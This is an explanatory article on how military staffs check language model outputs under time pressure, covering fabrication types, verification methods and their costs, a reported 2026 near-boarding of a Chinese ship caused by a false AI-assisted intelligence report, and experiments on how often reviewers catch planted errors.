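# Human checking of language model outputs in military staff work under time pressure

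## What does checking a model's output involve in a command post?

Military analysts and staff officers now use language models to draft intelligence summaries, plans and orders. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. The best-known products are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Their text usually reads well, but some of it is false. Under official rules, a person is answerable for the finished document, so someone on the staff has to check whether the model's statements are true before anyone acts on them. This check is called verification. In 2026, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false AI-assisted report.

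### The staff and its clock

A command post is where a commander's staff gathers information, plans and issues orders. It may be a building, a few tents or the back of some vehicles. In a brigade (a formation of a few thousand soldiers), an intelligence officer and a handful of analysts track the enemy and study the terrain. An operations officer oversees planning and the current fight, a fire support officer plans artillery and air strikes, and other sections handle supply, engineering and communications. An executive officer keeps them all working on the same plan.

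Analysts and staff officers mostly produce documents. Analysts write reports on single events and summaries that combine many reports. Staff officers write warning orders, which give subordinate units early notice of a task, and operations orders, which set out the whole plan, along with the accompanying timelines and tables. The US Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual whose planning chapters the Army replaced in 2005, lists seven planning steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and the production of orders. The process still has seven steps.

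Time is short because the enemy is planning too. The US Marine Corps' planning manual, *MCDP 5*, is based on a view of war as a "time-competitive" clash, and staffs use "tempo" to mean how fast they must decide and act relative to events and the opponent. Subordinate units also need time to plan, so under the one-third/two-thirds rule a headquarters uses one third of the available planning time and leaves them the rest. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie planned with AI tools on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and describe working to this rule in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

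Suppose a brigade has 24 hours between receiving a mission and starting it. The brigade may use 8 of them, leaving 16 for its subordinate units. The battalions keep about 5 hours 20 minutes, the companies about 3 and a half hours, and the platoons get the remaining 7 or so. An hour spent checking a model's output at brigade has to come out of the brigade's 8 hours or the time left for the units below it. Small units can have even less time to plan. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025), a paper from the Army's lessons-learned center, is about units that have one to two hours to plan after a changed order arrives.

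### Which models, and for what

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose service, runs on an unclassified network. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

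James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said on September 22, 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports that officials plan to put the same class of models on the secret and top-secret networks. Within two days, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher count. The two numbers can't both be current, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on. The 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, because *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had already reported it on September 1.

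The counts lump together an officer drafting an order and a clerk filling in a travel form. A single office can push its staff hard to use AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who had told their team not to bring in any product that had not gone through AI at least once.

Classified work runs on other systems, above all the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol's figures in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

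Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, came between those two counts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the *Washington Post* as reporting that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is on average about one target every minute and a half, though many people work in parallel. Over 38 days US forces struck 13,000 targets. Maven includes much software besides language models, so neither figure measures how much text a model wrote or how much of it anyone checked.

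Claude is no longer in Maven. The Pentagon refused Anthropic's proposed contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story in Prensa Libre. Each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American points out, so an analyst who has spent months learning where Claude tends to make mistakes has to start over with Grok.

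There is less public evidence about allied forces. The allied examples in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) are mostly plans and products. Japan aims in its 2022 defense plan to use AI to make decisions faster by 2027, and the French company Thales offers Anticipe, a decision aid that combines a wargaming tool with machine learning. Neither example is evidence that an allied staff drafts its orders with a language model.

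### Fabrications, and three ways to check a statement

A fabrication, also commonly called a hallucination, is a statement that a model presents as fact but that has no basis in its sources or the world. For example, suppose a model summarizes forty overnight reports and writes that an enemy tank battalion has reached the east bank of a river. None of the reports contains this claim, and the battalion is actually 30 kilometers to the west. The model also cites "Intelligence Report 0417" to support a plausible sentence about a bridge, but no such report exists.

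The Fort Polk captains list errors from their own planning: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement), and some travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. They also saw plausible names for control measures, the marked lines and points that units steer by, that were not in the original order. The invented names are fabrications and the travel times are closer to bad arithmetic, but a reviewer has to catch both, since either could lead to a missed linkup or to troops firing on their own side.

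The section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline, which may well be right. But the captains could only list errors that somebody noticed. Their account is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes that turn up in a draft order, but we can't tell from it what share of them reviewers catch.

A reviewer can test a statement in three ways, and they differ enormously in price.

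In a **plausibility check**, the reviewer judges whether the statement fits what they already know, without opening a source, which takes seconds. An intelligence officer who has followed that tank battalion all week will question the river crossing at once. The same officer will probably miss an invented Phase Line Oak if the real ones are Elm and Ash, because the name fits the pattern. A true report of something unexpected also looks less plausible than a false report of something routine, and in war the unexpected true report is often the one that matters most.

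In a **source check**, the reviewer opens the cited or underlying source and compares the statement with it. If this takes three minutes per statement, a document with 100 factual statements needs five hours of one person's time, in a headquarters that has eight hours for everything. The reviewer would catch the non-existent report immediately, because there is nothing to open, and would catch Phase Line Oak by searching the higher headquarters' order. A source check does not help if the source is wrong or the reviewer lacks permission to see it.

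Checking each line against the source is also a weak way to find omissions. The Fort Polk staff used a tool to extract the tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order. If such a tool leaves out a task, every line on its list can still match the source. The reviewer can find the missing task only by reading the whole order, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

In **independent re-derivation**, the reviewer works out the answer again from the original material, without using the model's version, and then compares the two. This is quick for a travel time. A column that covers 40 kilometers at 20 kilometers an hour needs two hours, so a draft that allows an hour and a quarter is 45 minutes short. Re-deriving a judgment about what the enemy intends can take as long as writing the assessment without a model. Re-derivation can catch errors that comparison with a source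 would not show, such as bad arithmetic and faulty inference. If the reviewer uses different evidence, it can also expose a mistake in the source. It is much less useful when the reviewer starts from the same bad report, or has already read the model's answer and is influenced by it.

The checks a staff has time for depend a lot on how the draft was produced. At Fort Polk, the plans officer talked through the scheme of maneuver aloud, and a tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. Because that officer is in the room, they can quickly say whether the order matches what they meant. A summary of forty reports by forty absent authors is much harder to check.

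### Catches and false alarms

Two rates measure how well a reviewer does. The detection rate is the share of false statements the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of true statements the reviewer flags.

If a document contains 100 statements, 5 of them false, a reviewer might flag 3 of the false statements and 10 of the 95 true ones. The detection rate is then 3/5, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 10/95, or about 10.5%. Only 3 of the 13 flags mark real errors. Of the 87 statements that pass, 2 are false, so the error rate falls from 5% in the original document to about 2.3% in what passes. Counting correct judgments would be a poor way to score this reviewer, because they got 88 of 100 right, while a reviewer who flagged nothing would have got 95.

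(Five in a hundred is an assumption. The true share varies widely with the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries. Those were models from 2025 or earlier answering short questions, and a current model that summarizes a document in front of it should do far better.)

The detection rate means little on its own, because anyone can raise it by flagging more. A reviewer who flags every line catches every error and has helped nobody. What a headquarters wants is a reviewer who is better at telling true from false, and that is different from one who has merely become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a standard way to separate the two:

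d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a higher d′ is better at telling true from false, and one who flags at random scores zero. The reviewer above scores 0.25 − (−1.25), or about 1.5.

After a warning about hallucinations goes round the staff, the reviewer might catch 4 of the 5 errors. If they also flag 24 of the 95 true statements, d′ is still about 1.5, and they have only become more willing to flag statements. If they still flag just 10 true statements, d′ rises to about 2.1, and they have become better at telling errors from true statements. Every flag calls for a source check. At three minutes each, the checks take 84 minutes in the first case and 42 in the second.

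A 60% detection rate applies to each error separately, and a single missed error can be enough to wreck an operation. If the catches are independent, the chance of catching all five errors is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one false statement gets through in roughly 92 documents out of 100. The reviewer would need to catch each error with a probability of about 87% to have even odds of a clean document, and about 98% to have a 90% chance of one.

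The assumption that catches are independent is probably not quite true. The same reviewer, fresh or exhausted, checks every error in a document, and the errors may share a source that the reviewer has no time to open, so the reviewer tends to catch or miss them together. In the extreme case, the reviewer finds all five errors 60% of the time and none of them 40% of the time. With independent catches, the chance of a clean document is only about 8%, and the chance of missing all five errors is about 1%.

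Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer with this bias reads that the tank battalion has crossed the river, finds the sentence clear and specific, and never opens the reports. Kane and Chaudhry see the danger especially in targeting, where a model's recommendations come with precise coordinates and a ranking, which makes reviewers more likely to defer to them. The bias can make reviewers readier to let statements pass, which lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. It can also leave them with less evidence to judge by, which lowers d′. Telling such reviewers to be more careful may make them flag more statements, but it gives them no new evidence about where the battalion is.

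## What happened when a false AI-assisted report reached US forces?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program circulated in the US military. US forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked into the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

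Other outlets' accounts rely on CNN's story, so they don't corroborate it. CNN's sources were four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes a long excerpt that shows which sources made each claim. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. A single source called the AI-assisted report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

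The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The outline of the story is probably right, since several people gave overlapping accounts, but the details are less certain, and some have already changed in the retelling. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the analyst discovers the problem, but CNN reported that officials discovered it and that the analyst had put the report together.

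### From the manifest to the boarding party

The fullest retelling is Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest (its official cargo list) into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a regional headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from classified government databases and gave the wrong answer about the cargo.

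The analyst could have caught the error at that point with a source check, by opening the manifest and the intercepts to see whether any of them supported the chatbot's answer. The published accounts don't show whether the analyst did this, but if so, the check failed, because the report went out.

A source check would have caught a fabrication but not a faulty inference. Suppose the manifest listed irrigation pumps, the intercepts were about something else, and the chatbot wrote "centrifuge parts". Anyone who read the manifest would have seen the mismatch within minutes. But suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which are used both in ordinary factories and in uranium enrichment, and an intercept tied the buyer to a suspect company. Every source would then check out. To find the mistake, someone who knows the nuclear trade would have had to work through the evidence again without the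 chatbot's answer. CNN reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, which fits both cases. The manifest alone could not have shown what the cargo was, because smugglers rarely declare it accurately.

The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This step can be checked by comparing the finished report with the chatbot's first answer and the manifest, because a rewrite can easily drop a qualifier such as "possibly". Nobody has reported whether the analyst made that comparison, or whether the first answer contained any qualifiers. Official formatting can discourage checking, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar layout made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Going by CNN's wording, officials "found" that AI had helped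 to write the report only when they dug into it, so the report probably carried no clear notice of this, or its readers overlooked the notice.

A second person could have reviewed the report before it circulated, but Schuler mentions no supervisor or second reader. Perhaps nobody else looked at it, or perhaps CNN's sources never raised the subject. There may have been no rule requiring a second look at the AI's part in the work, since CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and the intelligence agencies.

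Readers of the report could ask whether it was plausible, and it probably was. The United States was at war with Iran. Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026) summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting that US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile program. (The post is partisan and gets some of CNN's details wrong, so it is a weak source.) An officer who remembered that raid would have had little reason to doubt a report of another such cargo.

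The last opportunity to check the report came before the boarding. Whoever was about to approve the boarding could have asked a different analyst to assess the cargo from the original material. Officials did make some check at this point, the only one that the reporting clearly shows. According to CNN, they "dug deeper into the report", which may have meant opening the manifest, telephoning the analyst or consulting another agency.

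### The gaps in the account

The most important unknown is what prompted that late check. If a routine review before every boarding caught the error, the safeguard worked, though only once planes were already in the air. If one officer happened to have a hunch that the report was wrong, US forces avoided the boarding by luck, and a different officer might have let it go ahead. The two explanations have opposite implications for how much to trust the process, and no public evidence favors either.

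CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so the claim that the report was "entirely false" rests on one source. The cancellation doesn't prove that the cargo was harmless, since officials would have had enough reason to stop once they no longer had credible evidence of nuclear components.

It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. A consumer chatbot on the open internet cannot access classified signals databases, so either the tool ran on a classified network or the analyst copied secret material out to it, which would be a serious security breach. The first seems much more likely, and it would rule out GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. The distinction between commercial and government tools may matter less than it seems, because Ynet reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are not necessarily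 very different from commercial ones.

It is not known how much time the analyst had. The war and the ship under way may suggest a hurry, but an analyst with plenty of time can also skip a source check if the answer looks finished. The incident is good evidence that a false statement can pass through much of a military system, but it does little to show that time pressure was the reason.

### The senators' letter

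Three senior Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Targeted News Service dates the letter to September 19, the day after CNN's story. The senders were Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon.

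The senators want inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to investigate the ship incident and a strike in the Iranian town of Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter at length. They ask for investigators to have unrestricted access and for more public disclosure of the findings. They also ask whether there have been other significant, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting.

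The letter adds no new evidence about the ship. The senators are suitably cautious when they cite "a public report" and write of a "potential AI-hallucination". They are less cautious when they refer to public reports that targeting platforms have "repeatedly generated spurious outputs". "Repeatedly" may be right, but the two incidents they name are of different kinds, and the letter as IANS quotes it doesn't give the number or rate of such errors.

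The senators' demand for inquiries is part of a wider complaint about AI policy. In January, Hegseth launched a strategy to speed up military use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to The Jerusalem Post, the strategy is meant to give three million personnel access to leading models at every level of classification. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. The senators object that the strategy treats governance as an obstacle. They also criticize the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on the use of AI in national security.

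The senators write that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". This is a good aim, especially when the product may lead to action against a nuclear-armed country, but human review can't achieve it, because even a reviewer who misses very few errors will pass some documents that contain one. A more realistic standard would require someone to go back to the original material and re-derive the few statements on which a use of force depends.

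An inspector general could fill most of the gaps in CNN's account. If the chatbot's logs were saved, they would show which system the analyst used, what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered and how many minutes passed before the report went out. Interviews could establish who ordered the late check and why.

### The school in Minab

The other incident in the letter was a February 2026 US strike that hit a school in Minab. The senators cite reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data, and according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that one of the targets was a school. Neither failure involves a model inventing text. If the database was out of date, checking the target against it would only have confirmed the mistake. Exposing the mistake would have required a newer source, such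 as a recent photograph. The missed note is in some ways more troubling, because somebody had already recorded that the target was a school.

Minab bears on whether people can check these systems' output as fast as the systems produce it. When a campaign opens with about a thousand targets in a day, a note attached to one of them is easy to miss. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But The Decoder reports that he also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that by 2017 it was already hard to find people for the work. A command may therefore have too few trained people to do the verification it is responsible for.

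### How much one caught error can tell us

The ship report shows that a false AI-assisted statement can get past its author and its first readers and lead armed forces to act. We can infer almost nothing from this one case about how often such statements get through, because we don't know how many others there were.

A single caught error could occur whether reviewers catch most dangerous errors or very few. If they catch 95%, they miss on average about one for every 19 they catch. If they catch 60%, they miss two for every three they catch, and if they catch only 5%, they miss 19 for every one they catch.

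The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. CNN heard about this one after planes had taken off and enough people knew about it for four of them to talk. Journalists won't hear about a false line in a routine summary if a reviewer deletes it, or if the reviewer misses it and nothing obvious follows. An error that is about to start a boarding also attracts extra scrutiny, and if nobody had caught this one, the boarding party would probably have exposed it by opening the containers. A false sentence about which road a supply convoy uses may never be checked that way. So the errors that pass unnoticed are probably concentrated in routine documents, where the ship incident offers the least guidance.

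The case also doesn't show that the analyst would have done better without AI. In 1993, long before analysts had chatbots, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. One of CNN's sources, as quoted by Brittiney V, said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." This may well be true, but testing it would require comparing analysts with and without the tool on the same material.

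Estimating a detection rate similarly requires knowing how many false statements were in the text before review. In a real headquarters, usually nobody knows this, but experimenters can because they can insert the errors themselves.

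## How often do people catch factual errors in model text?

In experiments where researchers planted errors in drafts, summaries and reports, reviewers found from about a quarter to more than nine tenths of them. Most of the experiments used doctors, and none used intelligence analysts or staff officers. Doctors are comparable in some ways, since they are also trained, short of time and answerable for what they sign. But an analyst may have forty reports to consult, written by people they have never met, while a doctor usually has only one patient's case.

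### Professionals reviewing drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), a team from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, ran the experiment that most resembles an officer approving a model's draft. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practicing primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

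Each of the four errors got past at least 65% of the 20 doctors. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis. One doctor caught all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. With so few doctors, the rates are rough, and an observed detection rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least another 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A headquarters that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those doctors as having checked their drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

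Radiologists did much better at a different task. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists proofread the same 100 reports. Half of the reports were clean and the rest contained 64 planted errors. People wrote the reports, so the experiment measures proofreading in general, not review of model text. The four senior radiologists caught 72% to 94% of the errors, the four attendings (qualified specialists) 66% to 70%, and the four residents (doctors still training in the specialty) 36% to 53%. They raised false alarms on 2% to 8% of the reports.

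The better readers were better at telling errors from correct text, not just more willing to flag things. One resident and one senior radiologist each raised false alarms on 2% of the reports, but the resident caught 41% of the errors and the senior radiologist caught 94%. The reader with the most false alarms, an attending, caught only 66%.

This test was easier than it may look, because many of the errors were contradictions between a radiology report's findings and its impression, the section that sums them up. If one section said left finger and the other said right finger, a careful reader could catch the error without seeing the scan. The military equivalent is an order that gives the attack time as 0400 in the main text and 0500 in an annex. But if division said 0400 and the model wrote 0500 throughout, proofreading the order will not reveal the error.

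Planted errors could be unusually easy or hard to find, so Shen and colleagues also used reports that came from two other hospitals and had failed ordinary quality control. A resident caught 62% of the 60 errors in that set and an attending caught 72%. Those rates are close to the ones for planted errors, though each comes from a single reader.

Detection rates vary even within radiology. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarizes an earlier experiment by Gertz and colleagues, which used similar errors and found that senior radiologists caught 89% of them, while attendings and residents caught 80%. Shen and colleagues cite another experiment, on head scans, in which human readers found 33% to 69% of the factual errors.

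*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to checking a staff summary than the message task or the proofreading, because reviewers had to compare a draft with a long source. Clinicians checked model-written summaries of medical documents against the source text, looking for important content that the model had left out. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions. Software that highlighted suspect passages raised the share detected to 79%. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers only 75 reviews by three clinicians.

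### When the model's answer comes first

Some of the text a staff reviews is advice, such as an assessment of what the enemy will do next. A reviewer has to reach a different conclusion to reject that advice, and this is harder than spotting a wrong date.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

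The doctors given faulty recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If those averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the misled group must have been right about 62% of the time on the other three.

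The 62% figure is not a detection rate, because a doctor who never opened the recommendation could not be misled by it, and one who felt uneasy about it may still have followed it. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. But wrong recommendations still misled some doctors after 20 hours of training, which is more than most officers are likely to get.

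*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

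The mammogram readers had the image in front of them the whole time, and many still went along with a wrong suggestion. Reading a mammogram takes judgment, so the result probably applies better to an assessment of enemy intent than to the name of a phase line, which a reviewer can look up.

The order in which people see information seems to be part of the problem. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. An intelligence officer could guard against this by writing down where they think the enemy tank battalion is before opening the model's summary. This is practical for two or three key judgments, but hardly for a hundred statements.

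### What a warning does

Doctors know medicine, so their results are weak evidence of how well readers judge statements outside their own field. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 members of the public each read 18 answers to general questions, without any sources. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had written six true answers, six with minor fabrications and six with major ones. For example, the true answer to a question about the sun's color in space was white, the minor fabrication was "pale violet" and the major one was a "brilliant shade of neon green".

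Participants caught 25% of the minor fabrications and 48% of the major ones. A second group saw the same answers with a notice that they might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. That group caught 32% of the minor fabrications and 57% of the major ones.

A warning could produce this result just by making people suspicious of everything, but that isn't what happened. On a five-point scale of accuracy, the average rating of true answers was 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it. The gap between true answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and the gap for major fabrications grew from 1.42 to 1.70. So the warned readers were better at telling true from false, if only slightly. (The percentages can't be turned into a d′, because many of the true answers that participants failed to rate as accurate probably got the neutral middle rating and were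 not false alarms.)

Such a warning might not help much in a headquarters. Even with it, people in the experiment missed about two thirds of the minor fabrications. Warned participants rated false answers as less accurate but were just as willing to share them. The sessions typically took about 16 minutes, so the experiment can't show how an officer would respond after seeing the same banner every working day for a year.

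People can do well when the check is simple. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 volunteers, mostly students, saw a picture for six seconds and then read a model's one-sentence description of it. Half of the 120 descriptions were false. The volunteers judged 84% of all the descriptions correctly. They caught between 86% and 91% of each of the three kinds of false description, which implies that they wrongly rejected about 20% of the true ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore roughly 2. They were comparing one short sentence with something they had just seen, and analysts' checks are rarely that simple.

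The results below come from tasks too different to average.

| Study | Reviewers | Material | What they could check against | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, in Medical Economics | 20 primary care doctors | 18 AI-drafted replies, 4 faulty | Patient's message, own knowledge | At most 35% for each error | – |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | 100 human-written reports, 64 errors | Other parts of the report | 36–94%, depending on the reader | 2–8% of reports |
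| Bedi and colleagues | 3 clinicians | Model-written medical summaries | Full source text | 50% of omissions | – |
| Nahar and colleagues | 419 members of the public | 18 model answers, 12 false | Own knowledge | Minor 25%, major 48%; with a warning 32% and 57% | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 volunteers | 120 model sentences, half false | A picture they had just seen | About 88% | About 20% |

### Which errors get through

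Small changes to true statements are among the hardest errors to catch. Nahar's participants missed three quarters of the minor fabrications, and the radiologists showed a similar weakness that varied with experience. Shen and colleagues grouped together miscellaneous errors such as wrong dates, image numbers and units, for example a lesion of 1.2 centimeters that becomes 1.2 millimeters in the impression. The four senior radiologists caught 37 of 48 such errors, and the four residents caught 11 of 48. Military orders contain many similar details, such as grid references and timings, and at night the person who checks them may well be the most junior officer in the command post.

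Omissions are a more complicated case. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, makes the natural argument that they are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Yet direct comparisons don't show that people are much worse at it. The 12 radiologists caught 62% of omissions, against about 65% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that Biro's doctors also caught omissions about as often as objective errors. (Software reviewers, which Fox and colleagues tested, were far worse on omissions.)

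But the missing item was on the screen in both of those experiments. The radiologists could see a finding that the impression omitted, and the doctors could see warning signs in a patient's message that the draft did not address. An analyst who reads a summary of forty reports has nothing on the screen to reveal an omission unless they also read the reports. Bedi's clinicians had the source available and still found only half of what was missing. That result is probably the better guide to the analyst's kind of work.

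Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of the notes that AI "scribes" draft from medical consultations, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. If the same holds for military summaries, most of the errors that reviewers miss will be omissions, even if reviewers catch omissions as often as other errors.

Some omissions are a matter of opinion. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, two clinicians independently marked the omissions in the same documents. Their agreement scored 0.85 on one type of document and 0.72 on another, where 1 means full agreement. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, auditors found six omissions in 50 model drafts, but doctors who wrote the notes by hand had left out the same items 58% of the time. A commander and an intelligence officer may disagree just as much about what belongs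 in a one-page summary.

Readers accept claims outside their knowledge because nothing about them looks wrong. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work while thinking aloud. The participants did not know that the study was about checking. They often went to a source because a statement clashed with something they already knew. On unfamiliar topics, some took extra care, but one accepted what sounded plausible, and another decided that a method they had never heard of was useful and moved on.

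The participants also weighed the effort of checking against its possible benefit. Six noticed inaccuracies and left them uncorrected. One of them saw that the model had named the wrong version of a piece of software but decided that it made no difference, which was reasonable for that person's purpose. Leaving a wrong unit designation uncorrected is riskier, because the person who leaves the error may not know who will act on it.

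Checking an item and finding no error made people less careful afterwards. One researcher looked up a quotation, saw that it was accurate, and then accepted the next two without looking. Several others put off checking until they used the material in a paper. An academic can wait because the paper is months away, but an analyst's summary may be in someone else's order within the hour.

The study had 16 participants and did not count the errors they faced, so it can explain how people choose what to check but not how often they choose well. Surveys have a similar limit because people can only report the fabrications they noticed. In Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of users said that they had come across fabrications, and more than half of those had recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a sign that would be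 missing from a well-written fabrication.

Zhu and colleagues' recordings of their volunteers' brain activity fit this account. Early brain responses associated with attention were stronger for false words than for true ones when people spotted the false word, but not when they missed it. This suggests that people never noticed anything odd about many of the errors they missed. If so, telling reviewers to double-check anything doubtful would do little to catch those errors, and reviewers would need to check some statements against a source regardless of how doubtful they seemed.

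### Real errors are rarer

Shen's radiologists and Zhu's volunteers knew they were looking for errors, and half of their material was faulty. Two thirds of the answers in Nahar's experiment were false. Errors in a staff's real drafts should be far rarer, and rare errors are easier to miss.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and the classic evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

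The effect also holds for professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added known cases to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When they read the same cases in a test set where half showed cancer, they missed about 12%.

There is less evidence for a prevalence effect in text. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people handling email were worse at catching malicious messages when these were rarer. Handling email is closer to staff work than screening luggage is, but spotting a malicious attachment is different from spotting a false sentence in a fluent paragraph. The experiments on model text described above didn't test the effect, because none of them varied the share of errors. Biro and colleagues suggest it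 as an explanation for their results. Fourteen of their 18 drafts were sound, which they think may have made the doctors less vigilant.

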